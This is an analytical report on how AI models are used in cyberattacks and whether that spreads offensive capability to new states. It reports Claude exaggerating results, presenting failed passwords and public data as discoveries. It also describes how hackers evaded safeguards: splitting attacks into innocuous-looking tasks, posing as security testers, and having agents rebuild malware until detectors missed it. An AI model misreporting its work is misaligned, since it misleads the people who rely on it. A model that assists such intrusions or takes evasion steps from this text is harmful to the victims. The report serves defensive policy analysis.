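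The hackers entered a target into their own software, which divided the attack into small technical tasks for several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The hackers also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defenses. Claude scanned the target's systems, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. The hackers decided when to move from scanning to attacking, approved the use of stolen passwords and chose which data to take.

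*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic, describes one intrusion in more detail. The model exploited a flaw in a public web server to send commands into the victim's internal cloud network, where it found keys that let it reach other systems. It changed its approach when it encountered unexpected equipment, but a person directed the final download.

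Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. At ten minutes for every four hours, one person could in principle supervise 24 such intrusions at once. The real number would be lower because people had to check the model's claims, which were often exaggerated. The model reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries.

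Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded, or roughly one in six if a handful means about five. Nobody knows how well the same hackers would have done without AI, so its clearest benefit in this case was the labor it saved.

Most of this account depends on Anthropic's word. The company named no victims and published no server addresses or malware signatures that other security companies could look for in their records. It could see what the hackers asked Claude to do, but not what they did with other tools, so the 80 to 90 percent figure probably leaves out some human work. The law firm Mishcon de Reya cautions that skilled hackers may use open models or other companies' models to avoid Anthropic's monitoring.

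Anthropic also has mixed motives. It benefits from publicity about how powerful its model is, and it recommends Claude to defenders in the same report. But it also had to admit that its safeguards had failed long enough for the intrusions to happen.

Anthropic described the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and found evidence that it passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying. The hackers mostly used free security software that anyone can download, and wrote their own software to connect those tools to Claude. Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups could potentially carry out similar attacks.

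### A Russian group's automated toolkit

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a second, better-documented state case, a spying campaign against more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reports linking the hackers to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments consider part of Russia's foreign intelligence service.

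The hackers were especially interested in military drones. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the development software for a drone's vision system, which they spent several days taking apart. They also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, so they could send malware to guests connected with Ukraine. In North Africa, they stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority.

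The group used AI at every stage, including two where laboratory tests had found little evidence that it would help attackers. One was infrastructure, where the group's automated workflows researched and registered web addresses, set up servers and sent deceptive emails from them. A person stepped in mainly to improve the workflows' instructions.

The other is avoiding detection. AI agents checked whether security products recognized the group's malware. If a product did, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer recognized it. Anthropic thinks this could, at least in theory, let skilled attackers get past new defenses faster than companies can install them.

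That would be a real change, but getting malware past a security product is easier than hiding from people watching a network. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls for AI, cites a finding by Britain's NCSC that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. The two findings could both be right, because a skilled group can use AI to disguise its files and still be noisy enough to detect once it is inside a network.

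Outsiders can check more of this case than of the Chinese one, because Anthropic named the malware and Microsoft had already described the hotel Wi-Fi method in July 2026. Microsoft's report supports the claim that the attacks happened, but the evidence that AI ran so much of the campaign comes mainly from Anthropic.

### How companies detect the use of AI

A company that supplies an AI model can read the requests hackers send to it, while one that finds malware on a victim's computer usually has to guess whether AI helped write it. *FragBench* (2026), a study of how attackers hide harmful requests among harmless ones, separates these two kinds of evidence in a list of incidents reported by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft.

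OpenAI directly observed a hacker using its models to improve a program for controlling other people's computers. It also saw a Russian-linked influence operation use ChatGPT to write articles in Spanish, which is propaganda rather than hacking. Google inferred from the style of a phishing kit reported in February 2026 that its makers had used AI. Such inferences will become less useful as ordinary programmers also let AI write most of their code.

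By September 2026, Google's threat intelligence group was reporting that criminals and state-sponsored hackers increasingly used AI to automate and expand their attacks. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026), a SecurityWeek article, makes a stronger claim in its headline, but the claim is limited to reach. An attacker can reach thousands of badly protected companies without being able to break into a particular well-protected one.

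The most prominent cases are unusual. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67 percent used Claude to develop malware, but only 6.5 percent used it to move through a network after breaking in. Most of these users therefore used AI to prepare attacks, while the Chinese group also used it to carry them out.

The share of accounts that Anthropic scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the period to 56 percent in the second, though the researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. Users' technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of their score (0.28), which suggests that beginners can get substantial help from AI. But the score includes potential as well as actual harm, and Claude judged users' skill from their requests. The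 study also did not give separate results for states and criminals.

### Established powers and newcomers

The table shows who was behind the main cases and whether they could already hack without AI.

| Case | Who used AI | Already capable? | Evidence that they used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign against about 30 organizations, 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored group | Yes | Anthropic saw the requests |
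| Identity fraud at large American companies, 2025 | North Koreans | The state was, but the individuals may not have been | Anthropic saw the requests |
| Spying on Ukraine and drone makers, 2026 | Russian group | Yes | Anthropic saw the requests, and Microsoft described part of the campaign |
| Data theft and extortion, 2026 | Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Probably, to varying degrees | Anthropic saw the requests |
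| Production of exploits, 2026 | Chinese undergraduates | Possibly not | Anthropic's account |

All three state-linked cases in the table involve countries that were already among the four most active in public counts: China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to HSToday, the NCSC's 2025 annual review reported that all four were using language models to improve existing methods, such as researching targets and avoiding detection, rather than to invent new kinds of attack.

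Three cases are weak evidence that newcomers are not using AI. The four countries account for 77 percent of the operations in the Council on Foreign Relations' tracker. If operations that used AI were a random sample of those, all three cases would come from the four countries about 46 percent of the time. Attackers that Western companies already watch are also more likely to appear in public reports.

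A state new to hacking would have good reasons to avoid American models and use an open-weight model, which it could run unobserved. It might also hack mainly its own citizens, as many of the smaller states in the public counts do, and its victims' phones and computers might never be examined.

Some possible newcomers are hard to classify. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* lists Yemen alongside China, Russia and Iran when summarizing Anthropic's September 2026 report. But the report also covers surveillance and weapons development, so the mention is not good evidence that Yemen is a new hacking power. The undergraduates in the table, whom CyberScoop describes as running an "exploit foundry," may be new to hacking, but their country already has many hackers.

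Attacks by unknown users are another possible sign that a new state has gained the ability to hack. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes two such incidents. In July 2026, researchers documented JadePuffer, the first known ransomware operation that an AI model carried out entirely by itself. In the other incident, someone hacked Thailand's finance ministry using free software for running AI agents. Neither incident shows that a new state has gained this ability unless investigators trace it to a government.

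The evidence that AI has helped new criminals and individuals is stronger. Anthropic reported that a politically motivated hacker with stolen access to AI models had kept up a campaign against several victims. The company thinks such a campaign would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. One affiliate of ShinyHunters used AI agents to steal more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organizations, in about 34 hours.

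Anthropic concluded that AI had closed the gap in labor and tools between state-sponsored groups and individuals. This seems fair for stealing data from whatever companies are easiest to break into. It is less convincing for attacks on a chosen target, because the ShinyHunters affiliates could move on whenever one company proved difficult. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts, so its affiliates are also an imperfect example of what a beginner can do.

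One of the criminal cases came closer to physical disruption. Hackers broke into an energy company and claimed they could remotely control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic reported this only as the hackers' claim. If it was true, they had found equipment that many households share, so an attacker could affect many targets without studying each one. Coordinating many hackers could also become less of a barrier, because AI agents coordinated with one another during a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

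Less capable states could also benefit from AI through the companies that sell them spyware. Anthropic listed commercial spyware vendors among the users whose activity it had stopped. A vendor that uses AI to develop exploits faster can pass the benefit to customers who have never used an AI model for hacking and so would not appear in Anthropic's records.

So far, AI has clearly strengthened some established states and has probably enabled more criminals and individuals to attack many victims. It is unknown whether AI has given any new states offensive cyber capability. Anthropic warns investigators that an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it, so a new state will be even harder to tell apart from a criminal group.

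### British and Five Eyes forecasts

The NCSC uses the British government's standard terms for probability. "Unlikely" means about 25 to 35 percent, "realistic possibility" 40 to 50 percent, "likely" 55 to 75 percent, "highly likely" 80 to 90 percent and "almost certain" at least 95 percent. The table compares the evidence so far with the main forecasts in the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025.

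| Forecast | Probability | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools give more state and non-state actors access to AI-enabled intrusion | Highly likely | Strong for criminals and individuals, weak for new states |
| Skilled attackers use AI automation to help avoid detection and expand their operations | Highly likely | The Russian group did both |
| Companies that sell intrusion tools add AI to their products | Almost certain | Spyware vendors misused Claude, though this does not show what they sold |
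| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers if defenses do not improve | Realistic possibility | Hard to measure |
| Fully automated advanced attacks, from start to finish | Unlikely | JadePuffer was fully automated, but may not count as advanced |

The last forecast looks the most doubtful. In May 2025 the NCSC expected skilled people to remain involved until 2027, and the Chinese and Russian campaigns fit that forecast. But AI models have since taken over a well-secured test network without human help. A single advanced attack without human help in 2027 would still not show that the forecast was badly wrong, because "unlikely" allows for a chance of about one in three.

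The NCSC also thought that in the near term only highly capable states, with money, expertise and good training data, could get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations. The two best-documented state groups were highly capable, but they relied on a commercial American model, so they did not need to train a comparable one. The cost of developing AI is therefore a smaller barrier to other states than the forecast implied, as long as they can get around a company's safeguards or use an open-weight model.

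In January 2024, the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the number and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. This forecast is harder to check because EuRepoC's counts leave out unreported incidents. The counts fell in 2025, but the total number of attacks could still have risen.

In June 2026, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years" (Computer Weekly, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, 2026). The headline is misleading, since the Chinese campaign had happened nine months earlier. The quoted warning is about how quickly planners must revise their assumptions, and it gives no probability of an attack.

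Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, was more specific in a lecture that month. He said that by 2028 attackers will "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across Britain's critical infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. This fits the public cases, in which AI makes familiar methods faster and cheaper.

In late 2026, the NCSC published *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, an assessment that looks ahead to 2028. The agency's annual review, released on November 3, covers the year to August 2026 but also includes forecasts to 2028. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, quotes the agency's judgment that China, Russia and "other nation states" are "highly likely" to use AI routinely in cyber operations by 2028. That wording leaves open how many other states there will be and whether any will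 be new to hacking.

The review also forecasts that AI-powered malware is "highly likely" to feature in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. A single attack would fulfill this forecast, even if it hit only an office network and no industrial equipment. The NCSC dealt with more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting organizations in the year to May 2026, so there will be many opportunities for such an attack. Ransomware is also usually the work of criminals, so the forecast is weak evidence about the spread of state capability.

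In a speech reported by The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), Horne blamed long-tolerated flaws that attackers can now find and exploit on a much larger scale, and stressed that AI had not created new ways to attack. In the annual review, 88 percent of incidents at large organizations began in one of four familiar ways, including deceptive emails and the misuse of valid accounts.

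NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the same review, adds that AI is "unlikely" to fundamentally change what hostile actors want. A state that sees little use for sabotage may use AI mainly to spy more. The agency's view of the technology is changing quickly. In December 2026 it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, only a month after forecasts meant to cover the next two years.

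## What the record implies for the spread of AI-enabled attack

Offensive cyber capability spread more slowly after 2010 than officials feared, largely because code was easier to copy than everything else an attacker needed, including the skill to use it. AI models weaken this barrier because anyone who copies a model also gets some of that skill. Attacks on badly defended targets could therefore spread within months of a capable model's free release, but a newcomer would probably still need years to sabotage a specific power station.

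### The bottleneck argument

The argument for slow spread has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Destroying a chosen target takes several inputs at once: skilled people, a way in, tools, servers, an organization with permission to act, and knowledge of the target.
2. Most states lack at least one of these inputs.
3. Having plenty of one input does not make up for lacking another.
4. Copying or buying code supplies only some of them.
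5. Capability therefore spreads only as fast as states can get the slowest input.

The counts of states fit this argument. About 100 governments have bought hacking tools and at least 61 have founded a cyber force, but only about seven have a public record of disrupting or destroying anything. The most widespread steps are those that governments can buy or set up by decree. The counts do not prove the argument, because they would also fit a world in which many states could attack but chose not to.

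If AI supplies skilled labor, it most weakens the premise that copying a weapon's code does little to spread capability. Stuxnet's code was written to attack one plant and was harmless elsewhere. An AI model can work on networks its makers never saw, and an open-weight model gives that ability to anyone who downloads it. In 2012, Michael Hayden and Sean McGurk warned that others could reuse a cyberweapon. Their warning was premature for Stuxnet but is reasonable for AI models.

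The premise that one input cannot replace another is only partly true. A persistent model can make up for the lack of a zero-day, and sometimes for the lack of an engineer, but it cannot replace a parliament's approval or supply knowledge about a plant that its staff never wrote down.

With AI, most states would still lack something they need for attacks, but many would no longer lack hackers. Murphy and Stone say hackers were scarce because software companies pay well for the same skills and because those skills go out of date quickly. One study they cite found that researchers who look for software flaws stay up to date for only about three years on average. A government with a good AI model has less need to compete for these people or to keep replacing them.

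Whether an attacker needs several inputs at once depends on the goal. Precise sabotage, such as an attack on a chosen power station, does require them, and the slowest to acquire is likely to become organization, political permission or knowledge of the target. But NotPetya's makers did enormous damage while knowing little about most of their victims. An attacker who wants only indiscriminate damage may soon need little more than a capable model and the will to use it.

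### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that sabotaging a plant takes six steps: entering the company's network, moving through it, avoiding detection, reaching the control equipment, learning how that equipment works and producing the intended effect. An attacker with a 70 percent chance of success at each step would complete all six about 12 percent of the time (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12).

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all six |
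|---|---|
| 70 percent at all six | 12 percent |
| 95 percent at three, 70 percent at three | 29 percent |
| 100 percent at three, 70 percent at three | 34 percent |
| 95 percent at all six | 74 percent |

Improving three of the six steps raises the attacker's chance of success by about 18 percentage points, and making the same improvement to the other three raises it by another 44. Even if a model never failed at three of the steps, the attacker's chance of success would be only 34 percent.

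AI has so far improved some steps of an attack much more than others. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, judged that AI tools could already handle every stage of an attack except the last, carrying out the mission. Models have since become much better at taking over networks, but tests have not shown similar progress in avoiding detection or damaging unfamiliar machines. For sabotage, the 29 percent figure is probably a better analogy for the present than the 74 percent figure.

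An attacker who can try again has better odds. Ten tries, each with a 12 percent chance of success, give a 72 percent chance of at least one success if a failure doesn't change the odds of the next try. Repeated attacks on one company rarely meet that condition. The company may notice a failed attempt and close the way in, and a team that failed because it lacked a skill will usually still lack it the next day.

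On AISI's Zero Energy network, two of the three models succeeded on every attempt, and the third, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on every attempt. If luck had decided each run, at least one model would probably have had mixed results, so ten more attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have achieved little.

Suppose that three of the six steps in the example depend on something that stays the same from one try to the next, such as whether the team understands the plant. The chance of having all three right is 34 percent, so the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is also about 34 percent, rather than 71. Raising the success rate of the other three steps to 95 percent then increases that chance only from 33.8 percent to 34.3, because ten tries had already made up for most of the bad luck in those steps.

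The 71 percent figure matters most for attackers who do not care which target they breach. Ten companies have different passwords, software and staff, so attempts against them are closer to independent than ten attempts against one company. One success in ten is little use to a general who needs a particular substation offline on a particular night, but it may be all an extortionist or a terrorist wants. An attacker who tried 100 such companies would succeed against an average of 12 at the original odds, 29 with three steps improved and 74 with all six improved. Those averages hold even if the attempts are not independent.

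### Slow organizations and small teams

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available, but they argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast society changes. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced.

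This distinction applies well to hacking. A model can easily check whether it has taken over a server, and it can practice the task many times. Choosing which substation to attack and when, and predicting what the enemy will do next, are more open-ended tasks. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, AI will help a cyber force's operators much sooner than its strategists.

Their argument is less reassuring about attackers who follow few rules. It covers society as a whole, and many of the obstacles they describe, such as regulation and professional norms, mainly slow people who obey them. The Dutch cyber command would need a new law to use an AI model freely in peacetime, but a criminal gang would not. Hospitals and water companies also adapt slowly, so if AI adoption depends on how fast organizations change, it may be slower for defenders than for a small group of attackers.

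Small groups may also need less organization than before. Mollick (2026), in *The Organizational AI Gap*, reports that in almost every company that has adopted AI aggressively, a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive. Their companies as a whole have struggled to benefit, partly because current AI systems help one person at a time and do little to coordinate many. The figures are rough because they come from conversations with executives, who may remember the most impressive teams best.

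Even at the low end, three people would do the work of thirty. That would be enough technical labor for many operations, but a Western military also needs lawyers, target specialists and political approval. A large command could therefore give every member an AI model and improve only a little, while a few hackers working on their own could improve a great deal. If so, the slowness of large organizations would be weak evidence that attacks will spread slowly.

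### Cheap agents and smaller states

Dubber and Lazar expect military AI agents that plan and carry out cyber operations without human direction to spread rapidly, but for a different reason. Unlike a drone or a tank, such an agent needs no fuel, ammunition or maintenance, and it can copy itself. They found no public evidence in 2025 that any state had deployed one, but they thought the remaining problem was combining existing tools under a reliable planner.

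They think smaller states have a particular motive to build these agents. A state that cannot afford nuclear weapons could threaten to disable an enemy's electricity, fuel or water. It could also set up a system that retaliates automatically if an attack kills its leaders or cuts it off from the internet. They worry that this motive will push governments to deploy agents before testing them properly.

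The technical part of this argument has held up, because models have since taken over whole test networks without human help. The strategic part is weaker. Few victims of past cyber incidents made concessions, and a hidden foothold in a power grid is a poor deterrent because a state cannot prove it exists without helping the victim find and remove it. The foothold may also disappear when the victim changes its network. But governments sometimes buy weapons that work poorly, so these problems might not stop them from building such agents.

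Cheap agents would matter even if no government used them this way, because they could end the shortage of attackers that has protected many poorly defended companies. They could also make attackers harder to catch. Murphy and Stone describe how investigators identify hackers by their habits, such as how they design exploits or reuse malware. If AI agents write new tools for each attack, investigators will have fewer of these clues, and the threat of punishment will deter fewer people.

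Restraint also becomes less reliable as more actors gain the ability to attack. The Blavatnik School of Government's *The Digital Security Equilibrium* cites a US assessment that China is unlikely to carry out destructive operations outside a serious crisis, most likely over Taiwan. China has a great deal to lose from American retaliation, but other attackers may have less. If each capable actor had an independent 2 percent chance (an invented figure) of launching a major attack in a given year, the chance of at least one attack would be about 10 percent with five actors and 45 percent with thirty, even if no actor became more aggressive.

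### Who can use the best models

Some researchers think control of frontier models, the most capable ones at any time, will concentrate power in a few countries. The United States briefly used that control in June 2026. Anthropic had announced that it would extend access to Claude Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered the company to end all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026).

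According to *Sovereign by necessity*, on June 12 the Commerce Department required Anthropic by letter to get a license before giving either model to any foreign person, including foreigners working in the United States. The order reportedly followed the discovery of a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. On June 26 the government exempted certain trusted partners, and on July 1 international users regained access to the public model, with tighter safeguards.

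The cut-off affected some defenders more than others. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that Dragos and Cisco were among the early testers that kept access to a preview version, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its access. Access was still a source of tension between the United States and its allies at NATO's July summit in Ankara, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*.

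Winter-Levy and colleagues think the future depends on how fast the best models improve and how far they are ahead of cheap or freely available ones. They call this lead the "frontier premium." If progress is fast and the lead is large, they expect a "Chokepoint World" in which the United States has the means and the motive to restrict the best systems. Companies would also have to stop rivals from training cheaper models on the output of their own. Winter-Levy and colleagues present this as one of four possible worlds, not as a forecast.

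Few countries could escape such a world by building their own frontier models. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI, according to *Sovereign by necessity*. In a podcast interview summarized by Reed, Carnegie fellow Anton Leicht estimates that building such models would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws on earlier cyber crises to argue that middle powers are stronger when they work together.

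Running someone else's open-weight model is far cheaper. *Sovereign by necessity* estimates that domestic infrastructure for sensitive government work would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. A cost of $100 million would be one five-thousandth of Leicht's figure. An attacker would need much less because it would not have to serve a whole government.

How much this concentrates offensive power depends on which attacks require a frontier model. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* makes the same distinction for national AI strategies in general, between uses that need frontier AI and those for which "good enough" AI will do. An open-weight model has already taken over a weakly defended test network. Hardened targets still require better models, perhaps better than any that exist. So the ability to attack weak targets could spread widely while a few states kept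 the ability to attack strong ones.

Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* goes further, arguing that limits on frontier models no longer matter much. That is too strong for difficult work such as writing exploits, where open-weight models were still far behind in July. But Chinese and Russian hackers used Claude through ordinary commercial access, so nationality rules may exclude foreign defenders more reliably than foreign spies. Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* argues that the 2026 restrictions also weakened American cybersecurity.

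Two precedents give reason to doubt that control over frontier AI will last. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but the knowledge spread through publications and free software, and by 2000 the government had largely abandoned the restrictions. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because the United States could deny other countries the use of GPS. Frontier AI is harder to reproduce than encryption because it requires so much computing power, so control over it could last longer.

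Open-weight models are not a permanent alternative either. The best ones are Chinese, and *Sovereign by necessity* points out that China could restrict future releases, for instance if attackers used such models against Chinese interests. States that had kept copies could keep using them, but would fall further behind as closed models improved.

### Comparing the delays

A state new to hacking needs a model, an organization that can use it, and knowledge of its targets. The wait for a model is the best measured of the three. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the gap for GLM-5.3, a newer Chinese model, is within the range AISI had measured for earlier models. The 2026 cut-off was much shorter, lasting 14 days for trusted partners and 19 for international users of the public model.

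There are no comparable measurements of how much AI shortens the other two delays, so the estimates in the last column of the table are rough guesses based on past cases.

| What the state needs | Recorded delay | Estimate for a newcomer using AI |
|---|---|---|
| A capable model | 4 to 7 months for open-weight models to catch up | 0 to 12 months |
| An organization that can use it | About 2 years in Iran from founding a command to the Saudi Aramco attack, 9 years in Estonia to a top-level command | A few months for a small team with few limits, 3 to 8 years for a full military command |
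| Knowledge of a target | 19 months for Sandworm's first blackout | Hours to weeks for a weak office network, 6 to 18 months for a particular plant |

The low estimate for access assumes that the attacker gets around a closed model's safeguards. The high estimate allows for skills in which open-weight models lag further, such as writing exploits. The estimates for organizations are the least certain, because Iran may have had capable hackers before it opened its command and Estonia's government mainly wanted better coordination.

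Only some of these delays can overlap. A government can recruit and train people while it waits for a better model, but it cannot learn much about a foreign power station until it has a team. Suppose AI cut the time Sandworm needed to reach the control systems from five months to one, and the time it spent learning to use them from 14 months to seven. Preparation time would fall from 19 months to eight. For a state that first spent four years building a command, the total would fall from 67 months to 56, or by 16 percent. For a small team that was ready in six months, it would fall from 25 months to 14, or by 44 percent.

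Getting the model three months earlier would not speed up either of these attackers, because both would have it before they finished building their teams. It would matter to a group that already has hackers and wants to attack whatever is easiest, because waiting for a model may be nearly its whole delay. Restrictions on frontier models can therefore give defenders a few months to prepare for indiscriminate attacks, but they are unlikely to delay a newcomer's sabotage of a particular plant by much.

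If a state caused a blackout at a chosen time within a year or two of forming its first team, that would suggest these estimates are too long. The evidence would be stronger if the state had no experienced foreign contractors. Further thefts from badly protected companies would not be good evidence either way, because the estimates already allow for that kind of attack to spread rapidly.

### What defenders gain from AI

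Defenders can use the same models to make each step of an attack harder. In the worked example, AI raised the attacker's overall chance of success from 12 percent to 74 percent by improving all six steps. If the defender's AI brought the chance of success at each step back down to 70 percent, the overall chance would return to 12 percent.

Some evidence suggests that defenders can achieve gains of this kind. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, that only attackers had known about. Google said the discovery allowed a fix before anyone could exploit it. *Sovereign by necessity* also cites an IBM study in which companies that used AI and automation extensively for security saved an average of more than $2 million per breach. AI may account for only part of those savings, since such companies probably had better security in other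 ways too.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's 2019 model, which Murphy and Stone describe, gives a reason to expect defenders to benefit eventually. Extra investment helps the attacker when both sides invest little, because the attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, but it helps the defender once both invest heavily, because the defender can then find nearly all the flaws in a system that doesn't change. Real systems keep gaining new software with new flaws, so defenders may never get that far.

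Many organizations invest far less than that. Only 40 percent of British businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and only 19 percent had given staff any cybersecurity training in the previous year. A company that has not taken these steps is unlikely to use an AI model well. *Tipping the Scales*, a 2025 report on AI and cybersecurity, adds that defenders may be unable to afford the best AI for everything they have to protect, while an attacker can concentrate on one part.

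Uneven defense would protect some targets much better than it protects society as a whole. Suppose that 80 percent of companies use AI well enough to keep an attacker's chance of success at 12 percent, while the chance rises to 74 percent at the rest. An attacker who chose ten companies at random would have a 94 percent chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent. An attacker who could recognize the weaker companies would have an even higher chance. But a state that wanted to attack a particular well-defended company would have the same 12 percent chance as before.

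Finding flaws faster also creates work for the people who fix them. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes "Black October," a wave of critical flaws that became public in October 2026 and strained emergency response teams. Lambert took the strain as a sign that the system was working, because more people were trying to fix the flaws. That is plausible, but the fixes help only once owners install them.

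Kapoor and colleagues think society has neglected resilience, the ability to limit the harm when other defenses fail. Some resilience measures require no AI. Ukrainian staff restored power by hand after the 2015 attack, and Dubber and Lazar recommend keeping non-digital backups for critical infrastructure. In the worked example, an attacker with a 95 percent chance of success at each of the six steps completes the attack 74 percent of the time. If manual controls cut the chance of producing the final effect to 30 percent, the total falls to 23 percent, even if the attacker's AI performs just as well at the other five steps.
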